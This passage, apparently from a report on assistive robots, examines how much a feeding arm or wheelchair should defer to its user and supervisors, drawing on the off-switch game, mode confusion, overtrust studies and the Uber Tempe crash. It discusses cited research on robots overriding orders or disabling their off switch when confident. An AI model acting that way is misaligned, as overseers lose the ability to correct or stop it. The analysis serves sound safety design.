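If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot should therefore defer even to somebody who is wrong a third of the time. Other numbers give other limits:

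| Chance that the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Acting alone | Defer while e is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.40 | Act |
| 0.95 | +10 | −10 | 9 | 0.05 | Act |
| 0.95 | +10 | −100 | 4.5 | 0.34 | Act |
| 0.80 | +10 | −100 | −12 | 0.29 | Stop |

A robot that is 95 per cent sure about a minor matter has little reason to defer to anyone, but if it should be only 60 per cent sure, it will override people it should obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise caution designers that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. In the bottom row, the person's unreliability is a reason for the robot to stop rather than go ahead without her.

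A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original model, people err less when more is at stake, and the chance that they allow an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, somebody is wrong 40 per cent of the time about an action worth 2 or −2, but only 12 per cent of the time about one worth 10 or −10. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

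benefit of waiting = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s measures how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, s is zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for her.

### What the result takes for granted

To have a reason to defer to a person who may be wrong, the robot must aim at the person's good and be unsure what that good is. If it knew exactly, deferring would be the best choice only with a person who never errs.

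In the model, asking Ruth also has no downside. If each question uses up 1 unit of her patience, the value of waiting is 5 − 10e, and the limit on e falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The model also assumes that being switched off is harmless, which is true of an assistive robot only if "off" means the fallback state for the task. Finally, in the model, Ruth's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

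The assumption that she knows everything the robot knows is the hardest to meet. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. In their example, a software assistant is about to delete files for someone. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

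| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code but cannot tell the user which code it has, she should agree only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the old code can do little damage. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person reasons perfectly.

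If either the person or the robot can pass on everything they have observed, the other can make the decision alone. Sharing only some of this information is less dependable, and Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information made the best assistant defer to the person less. In practice, a feeding robot should include relevant observations in its questions. Ruth can't feel how hot the soup is and the robot can't tell how hungry she is, so "The soup is at 70 degrees. Shall I wait?" will get a better answer than "Ready?"

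### Can a robot do better than obey?

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a home robot receives thousands of orders and can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots serving a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that won't achieve it. One robot carries out every order. The other estimates what she values from all her orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

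Suppose Ruth selects her food with a switch and has chosen potato over beans at 19 dinners in a row. At the twentieth she selects beans. A robot that obeys her selection brings beans, while one that infers what she wants may bring potato, because her past choices make a slip of the finger more likely than a change of taste.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model of her is correct. It does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. The less reliable she is, the more it eventually gains over the obedient robot, although it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are right.

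This advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, the researchers removed some of the features that determined what an action was worth to the person. The inferring robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, since the inferring robot became more obedient and still outperformed the one that always obeyed. At Ruth's twentieth dinner, the missing feature might be whether the potato is burnt. Software that doesn't measure burning can only treat her order as a slip.

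Milli and colleagues propose a trial period as a safeguard. The robot obeys its first orders, ten in the simulation, and checks each time whether the values it would infer from that order alone would lead it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot goes on obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They also note that research on assistive steering usually assumes that the robot should help, although a robot with a wrong model may do better to defer.

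Neither robot in this comparison can ask a question, but a feeding arm can ask Ruth, "Beans tonight?" This takes two seconds and leaves the choice with her. The arm should ask only when an order is surprising and a mistake would matter. If it asks more often, she will have to defend every change of mind.

### Tremor, fatigue and dementia

In both models, the person's errors are random. *The Off-Switch Game* gives a different example of an unreliable person, a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose ability to reason is not in question.

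A tremor can make a person enter the wrong command without affecting their judgement, so the robot should make the input more reliable instead of treating the person's decision as unreliable. If a user hits the wrong one of two buttons 15 per cent of the time, taking the majority of three presses reduces the error rate to about 6 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent, which is plausible for a tremor. The robot should still stop at the first press of the stop button, because an accidental stop usually does little harm.

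Repetition makes fatigue worse. Milli and colleagues show that one common way of inferring a person's values leads the robot to the same actions whatever level of reliability it assumes. But their proof uses one constant level, and a tired person's reliability falls during the evening. The robot would do better to collect her important choices before dinner and keep to them unless she changes them.

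A person with dementia who wrongly believes that she has taken her pill may give the same answer three times, which would make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Wrongly refusing and wrongly agreeing also have different consequences. If she wrongly refuses with probability x and wrongly agrees with probability y, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 6x − 4y. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, this becomes 6 − 6x − 40y, and mistaken agreement lowers the value of waiting almost seven times as much as an equally likely mistaken refusal.

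For actions that could do serious harm, the robot should accept the user's refusal immediately but have a second person confirm the user's agreement. When refusing is dangerous, as with a heart medicine, the robot should call the caregiver rather than pressure the user to take the pill. A person with dementia may still judge well whether she is hungry or in pain, so the robot should not discount everything she says because of her diagnosis.

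### When the people disagree

Suppose Ruth says she has had enough. Marie is worried because Ruth ate little at lunch, and tells the arm to continue. At the same moment the remote operator sees on camera that Ruth's head has slipped to one side, and presses stop.

A single order of priority handles this badly. If the latest command wins, the outcome depends on who presses last. If supervisors always outrank the user, Marie can have the robot feed Ruth against her will. If the user always outranks supervisors, Ruth could keep the fork moving towards her when the operator can see that it will miss her mouth. A separate order for each type of decision works better:

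| Decision | Who should prevail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anyone who asks for it | A mistaken stop usually costs little if the robot goes to a safe fallback state |
| Continuing after a stop | The user, once whoever reported a hazard confirms that it has gone | The operator knows about the hazard, and the user knows whether she still wants the task done |
| Raising autonomy | The user, within the authorised level; supervisors can object but not impose it | She gives up the control, and they may know of a risk |
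| Touching the body | The user alone, except for a protective withdrawal agreed in advance | Nobody else can feel what the contact is like |

In the example, the arm stops. Marie straightens Ruth's head and the operator confirms that the hazard has gone, but the arm stays where it is because Ruth has refused. Marie can still try to persuade her. If a user can't speak, the people responsible for the user's care need to agree beforehand on what counts as refusal, such as closed lips, and the robot must not treat silence as consent.

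If anyone can stop the robot, an anxious relative could interrupt every meal. The robot should record who stopped it and why, and keep asking that person whether the hazard is still there.

Evidence on how people would settle such conflicts is scarce. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) is a study of a planned robot that would remind nursing home residents of therapy sessions and guide them there. Its 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The researchers interviewed people for 30 to 45 minutes about what mattered to them at each step and held two group discussions.

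All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal. One relative said it "should motivate but not decide". Caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of problems so that a person could follow up, and therapists specifically mentioned refusals.

Residents and caregivers disagreed, however, about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers feared that residents might fall or that they might not find them afterwards, and one said that safety comes first in this case. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend looking for designs that keep residents safe without taking away their sense of independence. One such design might be a robot that follows at a distance, if the resident accepts being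 followed.

The study covers one nursing home, and five residents can't represent nursing home residents in general. The robot would guide people without lifting or feeding them, and participants discussed refusals without having to deal with one. Still, the findings fit the table above fairly well: the robot may encourage a resident but should accept a refusal, and people disagree when a resident's choice might lead to injury.

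Supervisors may also disagree among themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel cite a study in which medical staff and caregivers considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. When the person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted it to comply at once, while caregivers saw watching the person as part of their duty. The designers responded with software that analyses how the person's joints move and doesn't store the camera images. A technical change like this can sometimes remove a conflict that no order of priority would settle well.

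### Blocking an unsafe command

A wheelchair that stops its user from driving into a wall is overriding that user. The off-switch game doesn't settle whether it should, because that game models a person trying to stop a robot that would otherwise act, while the wheelchair stops a person who is trying to move. A robot that overrides a command to move is usually less dangerous than one that overrides a command to stop.

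The strongest argument for letting the wheelchair block a command that would cause a collision is that the user would nearly always agree. Few people want to hit a wall, and an involuntary jerk of the joystick doesn't reflect what the user wants. The chair can also react faster than the user could answer a question. And if somebody is standing in the way, the user has no right to accept the risk on that person's behalf.

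However, the sensors may be wrong, and a chair that mistakes a curtain for a wall leaves its user stranded. Users may also want contact, such as to push a door open with the footrest or pull up close to a table. Able-bodied people take small risks all day without asking permission, and a chair that prevents every bump denies its user the same freedom. In the wheelchair study described earlier, users' requests for more or less help always overrode the automatic rule. Unlike a request for less help, though, a jerk of the joystick may not be a considered choice.

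The arithmetic depends on the obstacle. If r is the chance that the collision would really happen, C its cost, and B the cost of blocking by mistake, the chair should block when

r · C > (1 − r) · B

Suppose mistakenly blocking the user does 1 unit of harm. If bumping a table leg also does 1 unit, the wheelchair should block only when a bump is more likely than not. If falling down a staircase does 1,000 units, the wheelchair should block when the chance of a fall is above about one in a thousand. The harm from a mistaken block can also change suddenly. In a burning building, being stuck behind a curtain may be worse than any collision.

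This suggests that the level of protection should depend on the hazard. In front of a staircase or a person, the chair should stop and stay stopped unless an authorised person releases it in an emergency. In front of furniture, it can stop, indicate why, and let a second, deliberate command move it forward at 0.1 metres per second. That is a quarter of its usual 0.4 metres per second, so it would hit with a sixteenth of the energy. The user should also be able to see when the chair has blocked a command, or she may think the joystick is broken and push harder.

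Blocking a user's movement is a smaller intrusion than steering her somewhere else. If a wheelchair only stops before a wall, the user still chooses where to go next.

### When people trust the robot too much

Deference protects people only if they use their own judgement when the robot asks. The best-known evidence that they may not do so comes from research on evacuation, not assistive care. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Robinette and his co-workers with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building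 instead of the marked door the volunteers had entered through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot's directions, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suspect that participants saw the robot as an authority figure. However, participants knew that they were in a study, and the robot in the main experiment pointed to a real exit, so following it was not obviously foolish.

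On-screen experiments have given different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited online had to escape from virtual mazes in two rounds and could choose to use a robot guide in each. A bad guide either took a long detour or stopped at a place with no exit. Reported trust fell by 53 per cent after a poor performance, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot.

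Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a later virtual emergency in which a robot offered to accompany people to an exit. The table shows how many followed it:

| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| The robot had made no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| The robot had made a mistake | 60% | Under 12% |

A mistake alone put off relatively few people, but a mistake combined with seeing others go elsewhere put off nearly everyone. Wagner reports "mixed results" from physical experiments meant to check the simulations. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in real danger may trust a faulty robot more, partly because they can shift responsibility to it.

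*Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults trusted a robot significantly less after it made a medication error, even when its manner was warm. Military research is mixed on whether people trust robots too readily. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* argues that they did in a simulated drone task, where the robot disagreed with their choices half the time regardless of who was right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice, no participant reported following the robot blindly, although people may not notice when they do.

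Overtrust reduces the value of deferring. If Ruth approves whatever the robot proposes, her approval gives the robot no information, and waiting in the first example is worth 2, the same as acting alone. If she does this in a share f of cases and judges perfectly in the rest, waiting is worth 6 − 4f. If each question reduces that value by 1, asking is better than acting alone only when f is below 0.75.

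The robot can encourage independent answers by the way it asks. "Potato or beans?" makes Ruth choose, whereas "Potato next, all right?" makes it easy to just say yes. The robot can also show a supervisor the camera picture and ask what she sees before it gives its own interpretation. Marie may then notice that the lens has fogged over, which she may not check for if she first reads that Ruth has turned her head away.

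## What goes wrong when the recommended level and the real authority differ?

A supervisor with good judgement can still fail to protect the user if she is wrong about who or what controls the robot. Suppose the camera on the feeding arm fogs over and the software recommends handing control to a person. Marie reads this on her phone and assumes the arm has stopped. Ruth sees the fork still coming and assumes Marie has approved the bite. But the recommendation isn't connected to the motors, so the arm is still following its old plan. Nobody is overseeing the bite, although both women have good reason to think it is safe.

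Failures like this differ in which two things disagree:

| What disagrees | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended level and level in force | The software recommends a handover, but the arm keeps moving | Let the arm's permission to move run out unless the software renews it |
| Believed level and level in force | Marie thinks the arm is off, but it is only pausing | Announce every change, and check the design against what users believe |
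| Responsibility and ability to act | The care plan names Marie as supervisor, but she can't reach the arm in time | Give her the information, time, means and skill, or don't rely on her |
| Believed driver and real driver | Ruth thinks software is moving the fork, but a remote operator is | Signal remote control on the robot itself |

### A recommendation that changes nothing

In many robots, one program judges how the task is going and another, the controller, sends commands to the motors. A recommendation is only a message between them. At Ruth's dinner, the failure could unfold like this:

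1. At 0 seconds, the fork is 30 centimetres from Ruth's mouth and moving at 10 centimetres per second. The lens fogs over.
2. At 0.3 seconds, the software recommends a handover and sends Marie an alert.
3. The controller already holds the whole path to Ruth's mouth in memory. Nobody programmed it to react to recommendations, so it continues.
4. At 3 seconds, the fork arrives. Marie is still drying her hands.

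The robot's log will contain a correct recommendation, made 2.7 seconds before the fork reached Ruth. A test that scores only the recommendations would count this as a success, so designers should also measure the time from a recommendation to a change in the motors, for example by triggering handovers at random moments while the arm feeds a dummy.

A safer design makes stopping the default. The program that judges the task gives the controller permission to move the arm for only half a second at a time, and has to keep renewing it. If that program recommends a handover, crashes or loses its connection, the permission runs out and the arm stops. Engineers call this kind of timer a watchdog. At 10 centimetres per second, the fork travels 5 centimetres in the last half second and up to 2 more in the 0.2 seconds the arm takes to stop. That is too far when the fork is 4 centimetres from Ruth's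 lips. If the arm slows to 2 centimetres per second for the final stretch, the total falls to at most 1.4 centimetres.

The program that judges the task must renew the arm's permission itself. If a separate timer does this, the arm will keep its permission even after the program has crashed. Where simply stopping would be dangerous, the arm should enter the task's fallback state when its permission expires. Only recommendations to lower autonomy should take effect automatically.

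No one knows how often assistive robots fail in this way. The clearest documented case involves a test car, described below, whose software had identified an emergency but withheld braking.

### Mode confusion

A person can also be wrong about which autonomy level is in force. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was probably in a different mode than they thought, and the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so they couldn't see the ground.

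*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) uses this crash to introduce the problem. It also describes an MD-88 airliner that climbed past 5,000 feet, the altitude at which its captain had set it to level off. The captain didn't know that an earlier adjustment to the climbing speed had switched off the levelling function.

Mode confusion often starts well before anyone can notice it. In one small example, a machine has four modes but its user knows of only three. Pressing button A four times produces what the user expects. If the second press is button B instead, the machine enters the unknown mode. Its responses to the second and third presses still match the user's expectations, so only the fourth reveals that the user has been wrong about the machine since the second press. With a feeding arm, the surprise might be a fork that moves when Ruth thought it was off.

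Almost all the case studies that Bredereke and Lankenau found were about aircraft. They contributed one about an assistive robot.

### Checking a wheelchair against its user's beliefs

Rolland was a commercial powered wheelchair to which researchers in Bremen had added a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser scanner. It braked if it was about to hit something and could also steer around obstacles. The software chose which side to pass by projecting the path indicated by the joystick position. If that path led to the left of a doorpost, the chair passed on the left. If it led straight at an object, the software treated this as a sign that the user wanted to approach the object and did not adjust the steering.

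Obstacle avoidance started automatically when something was in the wheelchair's way. A user who hadn't noticed would hold the joystick still during the detour and then find the chair heading in the wrong direction. The designers had already dealt with this by making the chair return to its original heading after the detour. Bredereke and Lankenau wanted to find confusions that nobody had anticipated.

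Their method compares a model of the machine with a model of what the user believes about it:

1. List the events that matter, such as a joystick movement, a change of speed or a new obstacle.
2. Describe how the machine responds to each event in each state. For Rolland, they worked this out from its program code.
3. Describe in the same notation how the user thinks the machine responds. The user here was Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair a great deal. His version had four states: halted, under user control, avoiding an obstacle, and steering back.
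4. Describe what the user can see, hear and feel, because events that he misses can't correct his beliefs.
5. Simplify both descriptions to what matters for safety. Speeds from −42 to 84 centimetres per second became "standstill", "slow" and "fast".
6. Have a program called a model checker go through every possible sequence of events and look for a contradiction.

The rule for a contradiction is precise. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure, in this notation, is a trace together with a set of events that the machine may then refuse to carry out. There is no mode confusion if

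traces(machine as perceived) ⊆ traces(machine as expected)

failures(machine as perceived) ⊆ failures(machine as expected)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. The condition on the first line rules out events that the user thinks impossible, and the one on the second rules out refusals that the user doesn't expect. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects a ringing tone or an engaged tone. Either is fine, although the caller doesn't know which will come. The first condition is broken if the caller's own telephone starts to ring instead, and the second if the line stays silent.

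The comparison works in one direction only, so the machine may do less than the user thinks possible. Other researchers had required the two models to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau consider that too strict, because people who are aware that they don't know what comes next aren't confused, though too many possibilities can still overload them. Bredereke and Lankenau had first proposed a precise definition of mode confusion two years earlier, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002).

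The analysis found three problems:

| Problem | What happens | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | In a curve, the back of the chair swings out towards an obstacle behind the user's head. The chair reacts, but the user sees no reason for it | A light that stays on while the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back |
| Steering at a standstill | The user believes that the wheels return to straight whenever the speed is zero, but they can be at an angle | Correct the user's belief |
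| Slow senses | The user pushes the joystick forward, then to the right before feeling the first acceleration | Keep the timing of the controls slow enough for the user's senses |

The researchers noticed the blind spot while writing down what a user can see. The model checker found the other two problems, which were new to the researchers even though Lankenau knew the chair well. His mistake about steering could matter in a narrow space, where a user who needs the tightest possible turn should set the wheels before moving off. A user who thinks this is impossible will turn them while already rolling, which widens the curve, and may not get past the obstacle. The third problem is hardly serious at the chair's speed of 6 kilometres an hour.

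After the researchers corrected the models, the checker searched about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions and found no further contradiction. This amounts to a proof, but only for the beliefs one expert held on the day he described them. He had also read the program code, although the researchers say he didn't use that knowledge while driving. A new user would have different beliefs, and any user's beliefs can change or fade. The study shows that the method can find mode confusion in an assistive robot, but it doesn't measure how often users experience it.

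Two of the corrections changed only the model of the user, not the chair. The checker stopped reporting the blind spot once the model of the user included knowledge of it. But a tired user in a crowded corridor may forget the blind spot, so the light is probably the better remedy. Bredereke and Lankenau cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who blames most reported surprises on designs so poor that no plausible mental model could match them, which is a good reason to change the machine first.

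### Four causes of mode confusion

Each part of the comparison can go wrong, which gives Bredereke and Lankenau a classification by cause. Here it is with the feeding arm as the example and their design advice in the last column:

| Cause | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Marie believes that the arm never resumes by itself after a pause | Write down completely how the machine behaves, and base the training on that |
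| Leaving out something important | She has read about the pause light but thinks it has nothing to do with safety | Mark the parts of the description that matter for safety |
| Missed events | The kitchen fan drowns out the beep | Check that people can see or hear each safety-relevant event, and that they notice it |
| Wrong reasoning | She knows the rules, but after a phone call she forgets that she had changed the mode | Avoid choices that the machine makes invisibly, and signal those that remain |

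More training helps with the first two causes but not much with the others. Telling Marie that the fan may drown out the beep only gives her one more thing to keep in mind during dinner. Adding a light that she can see from the stove would be better.

The full comparison suits robots with a few separate levels. Where software adjusts its share of control continuously, designers would first have to divide the range into a few steps people can tell apart. They would also struggle to write down every response of a large neural network, but they could still check the simpler program around it, which decides when the network may drive and when a person does.

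### When user and robot see different scenes

A user and a robot can agree about the autonomy level and still disagree about which objects are on the table. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains such differences and tries to repair them. The team tested it at DLR on a wheelchair-mounted arm whose users share control with the software.

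In the main example, the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model infers that this probably means the green mug on the robot's list of known objects. It then finds that the robot hasn't located a green mug in the kitchen, and tells the user. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't need a complete model of the user's beliefs, because it can infer the relevant ones from the question.

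The software searches the robot's records in a fixed order and gives the first explanation that fits:

| Search | What it may find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects | The robot doesn't know this kind of object | A toy pineapple |
| Actions possible now | There is no real problem | The robot can pick up the mug after all |
| Objects located in the room | The robot knows the object but hasn't detected it | A purple mug |
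| Actions blocked for now | Something else has to happen first | The gripper must be empty before it can pick up the thermos |
| No match among the blocked actions | The robot never learned the action | Cutting an apple |

The user can then contradict the robot. If she insists that the mug is on the counter, a vision model checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't work, the software adds the mug to its map of the scene and asks her to steer the gripper towards it to provide its position. If she says that the microwave is open but the robot has recorded it as closed, the software overwrites the record. Unknown objects and untrained actions can't be handled this way and usually need an expert.

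The researchers tried two sequences on the real robot, then tested 40 situations three times each on a simulated copy. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right in 79 per cent of runs when an action was waiting for another step, and in 78 per cent when it had to suggest a way to recover. An image model without access to the robot's records did considerably worse on all three.

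Many of the errors came from names. For example, the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. A small dictionary of unusual terms raised accuracy on blocked actions from 79 to 92 per cent, but the test covered only 11 situations. One of the researchers and a language model marked the answers, and their marks agreed closely, but the same model had produced the answers. No users took part, and Besch and colleagues say a user study should follow.

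Overwriting the robot's record with the user's version has a risk that accuracy figures don't show. If the user is wrong about the microwave, both the user and the robot are now wrong, and the mistake is harder to notice than a disagreement would be. This hardly matters for a cup on a counter, but if they disagree about whether a kettle is empty, the robot should look again before it accepts either version.

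The system also starts only when the user asks why the robot can't do something, so it won't help a user who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. A similar search could still help with mode confusion. If Ruth asks why the fork isn't moving, the software could check in turn for a fault, a missing permission and an unanswered question, and give her the first reason it finds.

### A person to rely on, but no alert

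An organisation can make someone responsible for stopping a machine without making sure that they can stop it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Fortune (2018) quotes the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which said that Uber relied on the operator to intervene but that "the system is not designed to alert the operator". The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more exact account:

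| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
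| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | The software hands over as she starts to steer | Takes the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from the impact. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over if necessary, but she got no signal when the delay began.

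The car is also an example of a recommendation that had no effect. The software had identified an emergency, but even after the delay it didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not just make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. According to the preliminary report, this was to avoid erratic behaviour, while the final report mentions possible interference between the radars.

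An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late as well. In the driving simulator experiment described earlier, even the fastest drivers needed about 2 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. The more useful warning sign came earlier, when the software kept changing its classification of the object for about four seconds. With each change it discarded the object's previous positions, so it failed to recognise that somebody was steadily crossing the road. Slowing down and alerting the operator at that stage might have given her enough time.

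The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

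This tendency is strongest when the machine seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. A camera was pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB also found driver inattention in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, although those drivers were using driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. The Tempe crash, in which the software had identified a hazard but hadn't alerted the supervisor, is a single case. There seem to be no comparable investigations of assistive robots, but similar failures may have occurred without being investigated.

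Uber later removed the delay, allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also brought back the second operator and installed a camera that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds. The braking changes also apply to a feeding arm, which should withdraw even if it can no longer prevent all contact. Filming Marie's eyes throughout dinner would be harder to justify. The arm could instead ask Marie before the meal whether she can come within a minute, and keep the fork away from Ruth's face if Marie says no.

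### What a supervisor needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for checking such arrangements in advance. They warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. The framework covers AI systems in general and came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy.

The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. For monitoring, the right information must be available, and the supervisor must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, the supervisor must be able to act, which includes having the authority, the skill and the willingness. The intervention must also be feasible at that moment. The table rearranges these conditions into four practical needs:

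| Need | In the test car | At Ruth's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No alert when the software predicted a collision | Does the alert reach Marie, and does it tell her what is wrong? |
| Time | 1.2 seconds at most from that prediction | Can she get to the arm before the fork gets to Ruth? |
| Means | Steering wheel and brakes within reach | Can she stop the arm, or does her phone only show a picture? |
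| Competence | A trained operator, but not a watchful one | Has she practised taking over, and does she know that she is allowed to? |

The operator in Tempe had the means and the training, which is why the arrangement may have looked adequate on paper. But the needs don't compensate for one another. Suppose Marie notices an alert 90 per cent of the time. When she notices it, she arrives in time in 80 per cent of cases. When she arrives in time, the controls work in 95 per cent, and she then does the right thing in 90 per cent. The chance that her oversight succeeds is

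0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

More than a third of the failures get past her, although every figure looks respectable. Perfect controls would raise the share she stops only to about 65 per cent, while always arriving in time would raise it to 77 per cent. If she can never arrive in time, she will stop none of them, however well she is trained.

These numbers are invented, but a household can measure its own. Someone can put a dummy in Ruth's chair, trigger a few alerts on different days, and time how long a person takes to gain actual control of the arm. If that takes too long, the arm needs a lower authorised level or a fallback that doesn't depend on Marie.

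Some problems can't be seen by someone supervising a single meal. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two slower kinds of oversight to the supervision of single events. Developers or managers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and compliance officers check whether it meets its legal and contractual duties. Uber's unwatched recordings were a gap in the first kind. For a feeding arm, somebody should review every month how many alerts went unanswered and how often the arm kept moving after a recommendation to hand over.

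The researchers turned the framework into a form and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The form was useful in the hiring example because it showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other. No one has yet tested whether filling in the form prevents harm, and none of the examples involved an assistive robot.

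### Who is really driving?

When a hidden person steers a robot, it can look just like one that steers itself, as the guide robot did in the evacuation experiment. At home, not knowing whether a person is steering the robot can affect privacy, safety and the choice of a suitable level of autonomy.

The most obvious problem is privacy. Ruth may mind a stranger seeing pictures of her in her dressing gown, even if she doesn't mind a program processing them. Trust in the operator also made a large difference to people's sense of control in the survey by Yang and colleagues, but Ruth can't decide whether to trust an operator she doesn't know is there.

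Hidden help also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose that out of 100 bites, the software handles 40 easy ones and succeeds with 95 per cent of them, while a remote operator handles the 60 difficult ones and succeeds with 98 per cent. Ruth and Marie see about 97 good bites. If the software alone would manage only 70 per cent of the difficult ones, it would succeed with 80 bites in total. A family that believes the software did everything might agree to let it feed Ruth without an operator, and the number of failed bites would rise from about 3 to 20. The log should therefore record who or what controlled each bite, and anyone who reviews the authorised level should see separate success rates for the software and the operator.

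The opposite belief is dangerous too. If Ruth thinks an operator is watching when nobody is connected, she may agree to eat while Marie is out of the house.

One safeguard is to let the user decide when remote control begins. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered owners the option to schedule a time for a 1X employee to guide the robot through a chore it couldn't yet do. The person who books a session knows about it, but a partner who comes home early or a visiting nurse may not. Any robot that works this way therefore also needs different signals on its body for when a person is watching and when a person is steering.

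The signal should depend on the connection itself, so that no picture or command can pass while the signal is off. If a separate program switches it on, that program can fail while the operator stays connected, and the robot will again display the wrong state. A user who can't reach a button needs a spoken command that ends the session. Ending the session has to put the robot into its fallback state, because the operator may be using the robot to hold a fork in front of the user.

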